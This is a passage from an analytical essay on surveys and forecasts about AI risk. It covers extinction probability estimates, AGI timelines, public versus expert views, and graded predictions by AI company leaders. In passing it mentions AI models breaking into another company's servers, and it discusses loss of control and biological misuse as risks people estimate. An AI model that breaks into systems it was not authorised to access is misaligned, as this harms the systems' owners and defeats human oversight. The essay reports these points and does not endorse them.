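These survey results don't measure how likely people think a catastrophe is. Someone who fears for her job but finds the idea of human extinction silly may still tell Pew that she is more concerned than excited. Jobs probably account for a lot of the concern, since 71 percent of Pew's respondents in June expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, said in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert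 Wiblin that people also fear that AI will erode basic human abilities and that nobody can really control it. The fear about control is much closer to Amodei's, but it doesn't give a probability either.

### The probability of a catastrophe

Rethink Priorities (2024) describes an American survey in which people estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1 percent, but the median was around 15 percent. Amodei's 25 percent estimate includes disasters much milder than extinction, so the typical respondent may well have been as pessimistic as he is.

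The best-known numbers from researchers come from AI Impacts, a project led by Katja Grace. Since 2016 she has run four surveys of people who publish at the leading AI conferences, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In the 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers and asked some of them what probability they put on "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent. These figures include futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of the world to machines.

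Other researchers in the same round answered a narrower question, about the chance that "human inability to control" advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Their median answer was 10 percent. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. This looks like another case of the conjunction fallacy, even though these researchers work with probabilities professionally.

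AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the next round, which took place in 2024 but was not published until 2026. According to Alexander, over half of those researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to extinction or similar disempowerment, so the median was at least 10 percent. In 2023, the share who gave at least 10 percent had already varied from 38 to 51 percent depending on the wording, so researchers may have changed their minds much less than the apparent doubling of the median suggests.

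Worried researchers may also be more willing to answer a survey about AI risk. Only 17 percent of the people invited to the 2022 round responded. In a discussion of the 2023 results, under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano considered a case in which worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as the others. If 40 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance, the true share among all researchers would be about 20 percent. By the same arithmetic, if half of respondents gave that answer, the true share would be a quarter. Even after this large correction, it would be remarkable if a quarter of the people who study a technology thought it had at least a one in ten chance of ending human control of the world.

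Selection can distort results much more than that. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 study of an audience at Harvard University, adapted AI Impacts' question and found that the median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 percent, about ten times the researchers' median in 2023. People who choose to attend an event about AI destroying humanity are not typical. The organisers had also changed the wording slightly and asked people to pick a range instead of writing a number, so selection may not explain the whole difference.

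Pew's own survey of experts found much more optimism. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports surveys of 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. The experts were authors and presenters at 21 conferences, which covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research. Of the experts, 56 percent expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Fifteen percent of the experts were more concerned than excited, compared with 51 percent of the public.

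The two sets of experts disagree less than they appear to, because Pew asked what they expected to happen, while AI Impacts asked about a possibility that most respondents thought unlikely. A researcher who sees an 85 percent chance of AI going well and a 15 percent chance of disaster would tell Pew that the impact will be positive, and AI Impacts would count the same researcher among the worried half.

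Jonathan Wiener predicted that experts would worry more than the public about rare catastrophes. Pew's results count against this prediction, because the public worries about AI in general far more than experts do. But on catastrophe specifically, who worries more depends on which experts and which members of the public are compared.

### Experts and superforecasters

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from specialists in dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and from superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions on short-range questions, mostly about world politics. The specialists' median probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 6 percent, and the superforecasters' was 1 percent. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3 percent and 0.38 percent.

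*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the superforecasters and specialists then argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much. Superforecasters are good at avoiding excitement, but nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction, and a habit of betting that things will stay roughly as they are works well only until there is a large change. About 42 percent of the specialists had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, so many of the specialists probably came from a community that was already worried about AI. The same selection problem affects safety researchers at AI companies.

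The Forecasting Research Institute later tried again with people it chose because they disagreed about AI. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports a gap of roughly 20 percentage points between the concerned group and the sceptics over the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers looked for near-term events that would bring the groups closer to agreement. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow the gap by about 1 percentage point.

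But the two groups' forecasts for the distant future were much closer. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30 percent, and the concerned group 40 percent, that AI would severely harm humanity within 1,000 years, through extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery. Much of their apparent disagreement may therefore be about when AI will become dangerous rather than whether it will. The comparison with the shorter-term forecasts is imperfect, because the 1,000-year question also included outcomes milder than extinction.

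### Percentages and odds

All the probabilities so far were percentages, and that format matters a great deal. Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 American college graduates. Their median estimates were a 5 percent chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2 percent chance of extinction caused by AI, which fell between the superforecasters' estimate and the specialists'.

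In a follow-up, the institute asked respondents from the same sample to complete the phrase "1-in-X" instead. It first gave them ten examples of probabilities, such as a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The median estimate was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, which was lower than the earlier AI estimate by a factor of 600,000.

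With eight billion people alive, a 2 percent chance of extinction means an expected loss of 160 million lives, while a 1 in 30 million chance means an expected loss of about 270. Nobody with a settled opinion about AI could give both answers. Most of these people presumably had no number in mind until the institute asked for one, and then chose something that sounded suitably small. One or 2 percent sounds small to people answering in percentages, while people answering in odds may think of a small chance as closer to the odds of winning a lottery.

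The examples may have caused much of the drop, since people saw some very low probabilities in them before answering. The institute changed the examples and the format together, so its test can't separate the two effects. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, wrote that the staff were "pretty surprised by the magnitude of the effect". The employee expected a smaller effect among the specialists, who had mostly thought about the subject already, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even if the specialists' answer fell by a factor of only 1,000, their 3 percent would become 1 in 33,000.

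| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American adults, Rethink Priorities | extinction from AI | 2100 | about 15% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | extinction or similar disempowerment | none | 5% |
| Specialists, 2022 | extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% |
| College graduates, asked for a percentage | extinction from AI | 2100 | 2% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
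| College graduates, asked for odds | extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.0000033% |

The surveys can neither support nor refute Amodei's claim in the sense that the public underestimates the probability of catastrophe. Rethink Priorities' respondents gave a higher probability than the specialists did, while the graduates gave a slightly lower one when they used percentages and a far lower one when they used odds. But the specialists' estimates are also only opinions. If the true chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is 0.1 percent, every group in the table overestimates it except the graduates who answered in odds. If it is 40 percent, they all underestimate it.

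### How large and how bad

Pollsters seldom ask people to describe the catastrophe they have in mind, so evidence of how severe they expect it to be is indirect. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel comes closest to direct evidence. Every month it surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Its survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026 used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

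In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts on average gave AI a 24 percent chance of reaching level 9 by 2040 and an 11 percent chance of reaching level 10. Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, the average expected level was 8.06 for experts, 7.89 for superforecasters and 7.25 for the public. The superforecasters' average had risen by 0.39 since the previous year, and the public's by only 0.07.

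The public expects smaller effects from AI than experts do, but the scale doesn't distinguish good effects from bad ones. Human extinction and a world without disease would presumably both count as level 10. The public also seems to expect worse effects than experts do. When the institute asked about AI's overall impact on the United States over 20 years, 42 percent of the public expected it to be positive, compared with 57.5 percent of experts and 69.8 percent of superforecasters.

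That 42 percent is also far above the 16 percent in Pew's February survey who expected a positive impact on society. Pew let people answer "equally positive and negative", which 31 percent did, and the institute's public panel consists largely of people who were unusually active in earlier research. The institute weights their answers to match the population, but weighting by age or education can't correct for the panel's greater enthusiasm for taking surveys about AI.

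People also tend to fear harms that fall short of catastrophe. Between 1 November and 11 December 2025, the pollster YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic (2026), asking how worried they were about each of 20 possible harms. Of those surveyed, 64 percent were worried about job loss, 56 percent about losing the ability to think for themselves, and 52 percent about misinformation. More people worried about criminal use, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue".

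This fits Amodei's suspicion that the public worries about the wrong things, at least by his standards. It doesn't show that people fail to understand how bad a rogue AI could be. They may understand but think it unlikely, or they may think about it less because losing a job is easier to imagine. And three of the most common fears (job loss, terrorism and surveillance) match risks on Amodei's own list.

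### How soon

The company leaders differ most clearly from everyone else on timing. The Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey defined artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do this on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

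The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, a condition newspapers would probably drop by writing "experts expect AGI by 2050". An expert whose views matched the medians would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40 percent, half of the 80 percent chance that it arrives this century, and the chance by 2039 at 20 percent. In January 2026 Amodei saw a very strong chance of powerful AI within a few years. His powerful AI has to excel in most fields rather than every occupation, and it has no price limit, so it could arrive earlier than the institute's AGI, but these differences in definition probably can't explain a gap of two decades. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had already found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the company leaders were warning about.

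Forecast dates for AI milestones depend on how the question is worded almost as much as estimates of extinction risk do. In the 2023 survey, Grace and her colleagues asked some researchers when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others when machines could fully automate every occupation. The first group's forecast reached a 50 percent chance in 2047, and the second group's in 2116. Since an occupation consists of little more than tasks, it is hard to see why automating every occupation should take 69 years longer.

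The Forecasting Research Institute has had trouble with wording too. In its early surveys, it described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each description as the best match. Readers complained that it had presented the answers as ordinary probabilities, and that even the slow scenario was very ambitious. The institute corrected its description of the results. Panelists answering the AGI question are also partly forecasting what other panelists will say, though agreement by most of the panel is at least a clear way to settle it.

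The public expects slower progress than superforecasters or experts do. The institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80 percent success for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If this measure doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's measure at 50 percent success has recently done, it would reach eight hours about five months after that result.

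On that trend, the public's answer is about ten years too late and the experts' is several years too late. The Forecasting Research Institute has also found that both specialists and superforecasters underestimated AI progress on earlier questions. This evidence supports Amodei much better than any comparison of p(doom) figures, because the dates concern something METR can measure. It is also narrower, because powerful AI in Amodei's sense could still be many years away even if an AI can finish eight-hour programming jobs by the end of 2026.

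### What AI can do now and in 2030

In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own employees. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do but very different expectations for 2030. By then, 91 percent of the employees thought AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery, compared with 39 percent of the public. Over half of the employees expected it to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work, while only 5 percent of American workers expected this of their own jobs. On average, the employees thought AI could take over 75 percent of their working hours, compared with 28 percent among American workers.

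If the public's view of AI were years out of date, people would have rated present AI far lower than Anthropic's staff did, but they didn't. Americans in the survey from late 2025 also rated AI's abilities highly. Across 14 workplace tasks, the share who thought AI was at least as good as a human ranged from 44 percent for service and support to 75 percent for research. Some of those people may have overestimated AI. These surveys therefore give little support to the idea that most people underestimate what AI can do today, even though about half of American adults told Pew in February that they don't use chatbots.

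They were judging ordinary work, however. People can have a fair idea of how well AI summarises a report without knowing that OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers in July. A list of office tasks leaves out dangerous abilities, which matter most for Amodei's argument.

The two groups start from the same place, but Anthropic's staff extrapolate much more steeply to 2030, which is the pattern exponential growth bias would produce. Self-interest and optimism inside the company could also explain the difference, as could differences between jobs. Many of Anthropic's employees write software, which AI does unusually well, so estimates of 75 percent of an Anthropic engineer's hours and 28 percent of a nurse's could both be right. Among people who use AI at work, 59 percent of the staff and 26 percent of the public said that it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less.

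Sacher and colleagues also fed each person's answers into an economic model. The median result for American economic growth in 2030 was 5.4 percent for the public and 17.1 percent for the staff. Respondents didn't choose these numbers, and the model's assumptions could be wrong. But the economy has usually grown by 2 or 3 percent a year in recent decades, so even 5.4 percent would be exceptionally fast, which suggests that the public expects AI to have much larger effects than an ordinary new consumer technology.

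In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the connection was about equally strong. The researchers think the groups have roughly the same view of how the labour market works and disagree mainly about AI. If so, Americans who adopted the staff's expectations for 2030 would probably worry more about unemployment. Anthropic's questions were about work and the economy, so the results don't show whether these Americans would also worry more about extinction.

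Experience with AI doesn't seem to make people more afraid of it. In Anthropic's late 2025 survey, 54 percent of people who used AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70 percent of those who never used it. The roughly 6 percent of Americans who used it daily both at work and at home worried less than the general public about each of the 20 harms. If people dismissed the dangers because they had never seen good AI, heavy users should be the most alarmed. But other differences may partly explain these results, since heavy users are more often young, male, employed and fond of new technology, and people who fear AI have a reason to avoid it. The survey can't show how anyone's opinion changed after they started using AI.

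### Where AI ranks

The 2023 extinction statement put AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but in a YouGov survey in Britain that year, far fewer people chose AI than nuclear war as a likely cause of human extinction. Respondents could pick up to three causes from a list as the most likely. About 55 percent chose nuclear war, 38 percent climate change, and 17 percent robots and AI.

A list reminds people of harms they wouldn't have thought of themselves. In Anthropic's survey, at least a quarter of Americans expressed some concern about each of the 20 harms they were shown, and anyone who chose even the second-lowest point on a five-point scale counted as concerned. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, Rethink Priorities avoided prompting people by giving 1,452 British adults three blank spaces to list the things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity" within 100 years. This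 is a good way to measure what is on people's minds, but it doesn't measure how likely they think a danger is or how much priority they would give it. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 5 percent will leave it out if they think three other dangers are more likely, and someone who thinks extinction is practically impossible may write "AI" to fill a space.

For *What 81,000 people*, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages about their hopes and fears. Job loss and dependence on AI were among the most common fears, as they were in the United States. All of these people used Claude, so the interviews can't show what people who avoid AI think of it.

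Surveys show broad support for action on AI. In the late 2025 survey, 71 percent of Americans, including 68 percent of Republicans, wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI. When respondents chose three measures that would help make AI good for humanity, 44 percent chose putting safety before growth and 27 percent chose slowing development for safety. In Pew's 2024 comparison, about six in ten adults and 56 percent of experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Of the 1,580 researchers in AI Impacts' survey, 72 percent wanted more priority for safety research. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

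None of the survey questions required people to choose between AI safety and hospitals, or to accept slower growth in exchange for slower AI. A person could agree that the government should do more about AI without letting it influence their vote. Amodei's complaint about priorities is also mainly about American policymakers, and none of these surveys covered them. If most of the public already wants regulation and Congress hasn't passed it, the main obstacle to regulation is probably not that the public underestimates the danger.

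Of the five senses of "underestimate", the one about timing has the best support. The public expects slower progress than experts do, and experts expect slower progress than Amodei does, so if he is right about the next few years, nearly everyone is underestimating the pace. The public also expects AI to change society less than experts do, but it expects more of the change to be bad. On AI's present abilities, it roughly agrees with Anthropic's staff. People's answers about the probability of extinction depend so heavily on the question format that they may not reflect a belief at all.

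## How forecasts and earlier warnings about AI have turned out

Nobody can yet check a forecast about the year 2100, but the target dates of many shorter-term forecasts about AI have passed. Most of these forecasts concern revenue, jobs or benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). They show which groups expected too little of AI and which expected too much, and they provide a limited test of the judgement of people who warn about AI's dangers.

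### Eighteen months of forecasts

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours and now writes about AI, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd (2026) concluded in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were generally the only group that overestimated it, and only slightly.

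He collected numbers from an article he had published in March 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel (which he joined that August), a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, and the *AI 2027* scenario. He then compared each number with the latest figure.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
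| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Longest task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
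| Largest AI company's annualized revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | about $65 billion (Anthropic) |

Todd's forecasts were higher than most people's for both FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. He expected AI to score 97 percent on FrontierMath in 2030, and AI came close to that score more than three years early.

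The largest error was also about mathematics. The median researcher in the 2024 survey thought AI would not solve a famous open problem until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Experts on the institute's panel had come closer. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd put the chance at 7 percent by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted such progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

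Todd, who follows AI for a living, blames two mistakes for his own low forecasts. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated all benchmark points as the same size, which is an example of exponential growth bias. When a model still fails nearly every problem, steady progress tends to multiply its score, so a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20. A forecaster who sees the first rise and then keeps adding two points will end up far too low.

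Todd chose these comparisons after many of the results were known, and he graded his own forecasts. Benchmarks and revenue are also areas where AI has advanced especially fast. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd says they were right. His forecast that the leading companies would reach $225 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

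He is rather generous to the company leaders. His rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months, or up to three times as long. An error that large matters more if it also applies to longer forecasts. In January 2026 Amodei said powerful AI could be one to two years away. With the same range of error, that means a date between early 2027 and early 2032, and a government would prepare very differently for those two dates.

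### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* returns to the institute's 2022 tournament, in which the 169 specialists and superforecasters also forecast many smaller events. Of the 172 questions, the 38 short-term ones now have answers. They cover subjects such as AI benchmarks, bioweapons, nuclear weapons and renewable energy. For the AI questions, the institute checked how likely each group had thought the actual result was.

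| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four results are closely related, because a model that gets better at mathematics usually gets better at exams too, so it is fairer to count them as one or two big surprises than as four. If they were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the specialists' forecasts about 1 in 500.

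The specialists may have forecast AI better than the superforecasters partly because they tended to expect fast progress, and AI advanced quickly. Different specialists answered the climate questions, but they also expected more progress than the superforecasters, and their forecasts were less accurate because the technology advanced slowly. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the specialists. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million.

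Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of the educated public. But the typical individual did worse than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

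Superforecasters have underestimated AI elsewhere too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a contest that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which people forecast AI scores on benchmarks such as MATH. The superforecasters underestimated the scores the most. In the second year the machine learning researchers' forecasts improved, but the superforecasters again guessed too low.

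Superforecasters seem to have adjusted since. In its survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI could complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. The superforecasters' median was 3.5 hours, slightly above the experts' 3.4 hours and the public's 3 hours. All three forecasts were probably still much too low, because METR's May result was already close to them with more than seven months of the year left.

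### Forecasts by people who fear AI

A survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, allows a rough test of whether people who fear AI exaggerate how fast it is improving. It asked 421 people, mostly its newsletter readers and social media followers, to predict what would happen in 2025. Three-quarters gave at least a 10 percent chance that machines better and cheaper than people at every task would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

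Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results. They predicted a FrontierMath score of 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. Their forecast was somewhat too high on a programming test (88 percent, when the result was 80.9) and too low on a hacking test (62, when the result was 82). They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined $16 billion in annualized revenue, but the total was $30.4 billion. So this unusually worried group did not generally exaggerate AI's progress.

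They did overestimate how much other people would care. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6 percent did. This gives some support to Amodei's complaint that AI gets too little priority, although a person can be very worried about AI and still name the cost of living when asked for the single most important problem.

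### What company leaders predicted

Company leaders often make predictions in interviews, without probabilities or exact definitions, so grading them takes more judgement. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 11 of the "loudest public predictions" about AI. By September 2026 it had graded five, of which only the prediction of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The misses included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete. Loud predictions are probably bolder than most, so these results can't show how accurate AI leaders usually are.

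The table below covers warnings and forecasts by company leaders. "Open" means the deadline has not passed or the speaker gave none.

| Date | Claim | Deadline | Outcome so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2019 | OpenAI: people could use GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse | none | OpenAI released the full model nine months later and had seen no strong evidence of misuse |
| July 2023 | Amodei: a "substantial risk" that AI could supply the missing skills for a large biological attack, without safeguards | two to three years (July 2026 at the latest) | Models give meaningful help; no known large attack |
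| 2024 | Musk: AI will be smarter than any single human | end of 2025 | Missed, according to AI Forecast Ledger |
| October 2024 | Amodei: powerful AI could come as early as 2026 | no latest date | Open |
| January 2025 | Altman: AI agents may "join the workforce" | end of 2025 | Missed, according to AI Forecast Ledger, though Altman said only "may" |
| March 2025 | Amodei: AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed for software in general; true at Anthropic by September 2026 |
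| May 2025 | Amodei: AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years | May 2030 | Open; white-collar employment has fallen, but the cause is unclear |

### GPT-2 and the biology warning

GPT-2 was a language model that could write several paragraphs of passable English. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 in *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, but released only a much smaller version. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and automate spam. Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of the researchers behind the model. OpenAI described its decision as an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right, although people often say the company called GPT-2 too dangerous to release.

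OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the full model in November 2019. *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (2019) reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". No flood of GPT-2 propaganda followed the full release, so OpenAI was probably too worried about this model. It was much better at predicting the kind of trouble that language models would cause, since stronger models later made spam and fake articles cheap to produce. Someone who remembers only that GPT-2 turned out to be harmless could wrongly conclude that its successors would be harmless too.

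Amodei warned a US Senate subcommittee in written testimony that AI in 2023 could supply some of the knowledge needed for a biological attack. He said a straightforward extrapolation suggested a substantial risk that AI would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years, assuming nobody put suitable safeguards in place.

The warning about capability has held up fairly well. In 2025, OpenAI raised its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which the AI Digest's forecasters had given only a 30 percent chance. A model can qualify for the high rating by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training who wants to create such a threat. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's GPT-5.2 probably met that standard, and points to another study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI would help.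 But when OpenAI first applied the high rating, in July 2025, it said it was being cautious and had no definitive proof that the model could help a novice do severe harm. The strongest version of Amodei's warning, that AI could supply every missing piece, also remains unproven, because a model can meet the standard for meaningful help without doing that.

### Code, jobs and powerful AI

Amodei made his prediction about code at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, in March 2025. He also said that AI might be writing essentially all code within 12 months. Neither prediction had come true across the software industry by its deadline. In October 2026 Anthropic said in a securities filing that Claude had written over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, as Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). That was 18 months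 after the prediction, at the upper end of Todd's rule of thumb, and Anthropic probably uses AI for programming more than almost any other company. Amodei had said in October 2025 that the prediction was already true inside Anthropic, but the September 2026 figure can't confirm that.

People can also overestimate how much work AI has taken over if they judge by the share of code it writes. Anthropic's engineers still direct the AI and review its code, and deciding what to build can take longer than typing the code.

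The jobs warning is harder to judge. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) reports that the gap came from companies not hiring rather than layoffs, and that the researchers named AI as a possible cause.

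The decline fits Amodei's warning in one respect, because a company that stops hiring hurts people at the start of their careers first. But the figures cover white-collar jobs at every level, and the decline began a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, when few companies relied on AI for serious work. Higher interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic could explain much of the early decline, though AI may well explain more of the recent decline.

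Even if Amodei's worst case comes true, the effect so far could be small. If AI steadily eliminated half of entry-level white-collar jobs over five years, about 15 percent of them would be gone by November 2026, a loss large enough to notice. If the number of jobs lost doubled every year instead, only about 3 percent would be gone by then. Ordinary changes in the economy could hide a loss that small, so the jobs figures for 2026 can't yet show whether he was right.

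Amodei's statement that powerful AI could come "as early as 2026" is almost impossible to prove wrong, because it gives no latest date. AI already fits parts of his description. It has solved mathematical problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve, and METR's measurements suggest that it can complete some tasks that take a person a week. Other parts are missing or in doubt, since expert reviewers still reject research papers that AI agents produce on their own. In January 2026, Amodei estimated that powerful AI was one to two years away, which put the earliest date at about 2027. That was about a year later than the date in his first essay, published 15 months before, although he had also become more confident that powerful AI would arrive soon.

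### Why being right about capability isn't enough

Nearly all the successful forecasts above concern what AI can do or how much money it makes. A forecast of catastrophe also requires an estimate of how likely capable AI is to cause one. Suppose two people both give powerful AI a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2030, but one thinks it would then have a 20 percent chance of killing billions of people and the other thinks half a percent. If it arrives in 2028, both will have been right about the technology, but their estimates of the danger will still differ by a factor of 40.

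The Forecasting Research Institute used the tournament to check whether better forecasters hold different views about long-term risks. It found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their estimates of how likely the various catastrophes were. Only some of those questions were about AI, so this is a weak test of whether people who understand AI's progress are more worried about it. But the result doesn't support using a good forecasting record to settle the argument about extinction.

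Someone who underestimated how fast AI would advance should still reconsider their estimate of the risk, especially over short periods. If they gave powerful AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2030, and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster if it did, they put the risk of such a disaster at 2 percent. Once powerful AI exists, the same assumptions imply a 20 percent risk.

Over a longer period, the correction may be much smaller. In the 2026 survey, the median superforecaster gave an 80 percent chance that artificial general intelligence would arrive before 2100. Suppose the superforecasters of 2022 had thought the same, and had also thought that only such an AI could cause extinction. If they had then become certain that it would arrive before 2100, their estimate of extinction would have risen from 0.38 percent to only 0.475 percent. Faster progress might raise it further by leaving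 less time to develop safeguards, but nobody can work out by how much from benchmark scores.

### Warnings that change what happens

A warning can turn out wrong because people acted on it. If fears like Amodei's led companies to block dangerous questions about biology, and this prevented an attack, the public record would look the same as if nobody had ever wanted to carry one out.

When people take precautions against a disaster and it doesn't happen, they can easily claim credit for preventing it, even if it was never going to happen. One check is to look at cases where the precaution was absent. OpenAI eventually released all of GPT-2, and the feared misuse still didn't appear on a large scale. For biology, models that anyone can download offer a partial check, because users can remove their safeguards. If those models became as capable as the ones that worried Amodei and years passed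 without an attack, the case for the warning would weaken. Companies could also publish how many serious attempts their safeguards had stopped.

A warning can also help bring about what it predicts. A manager who reads that AI will soon replace junior staff may stop hiring them before AI can do their work. This could explain some of the missing white-collar jobs, though the employment figures can't show how many.

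### What a safe year can show

Many predictions of catastrophe are about AI systems that don't exist yet, so the lack of a catastrophe so far is little evidence against them. If an engineer warns that a bridge will collapse under a 60-tonne lorry, a year of carrying only cars doesn't provide evidence that she was wrong.

Ten safe years are weak evidence against a small annual risk. Someone evenly undecided between a pessimist's 10 percent chance of extinction over the decade and an optimist's zero would, after a safe decade, lower the probability that the pessimist was right only from 50 percent to about 47 percent. Because nobody would survive to record a correct forecast of extinction, any list of such forecasts will contain only misses. Pessimists therefore can't point to a record of success either, and need other evidence, such as how AI systems behave in tests.

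### False alarms in other fields

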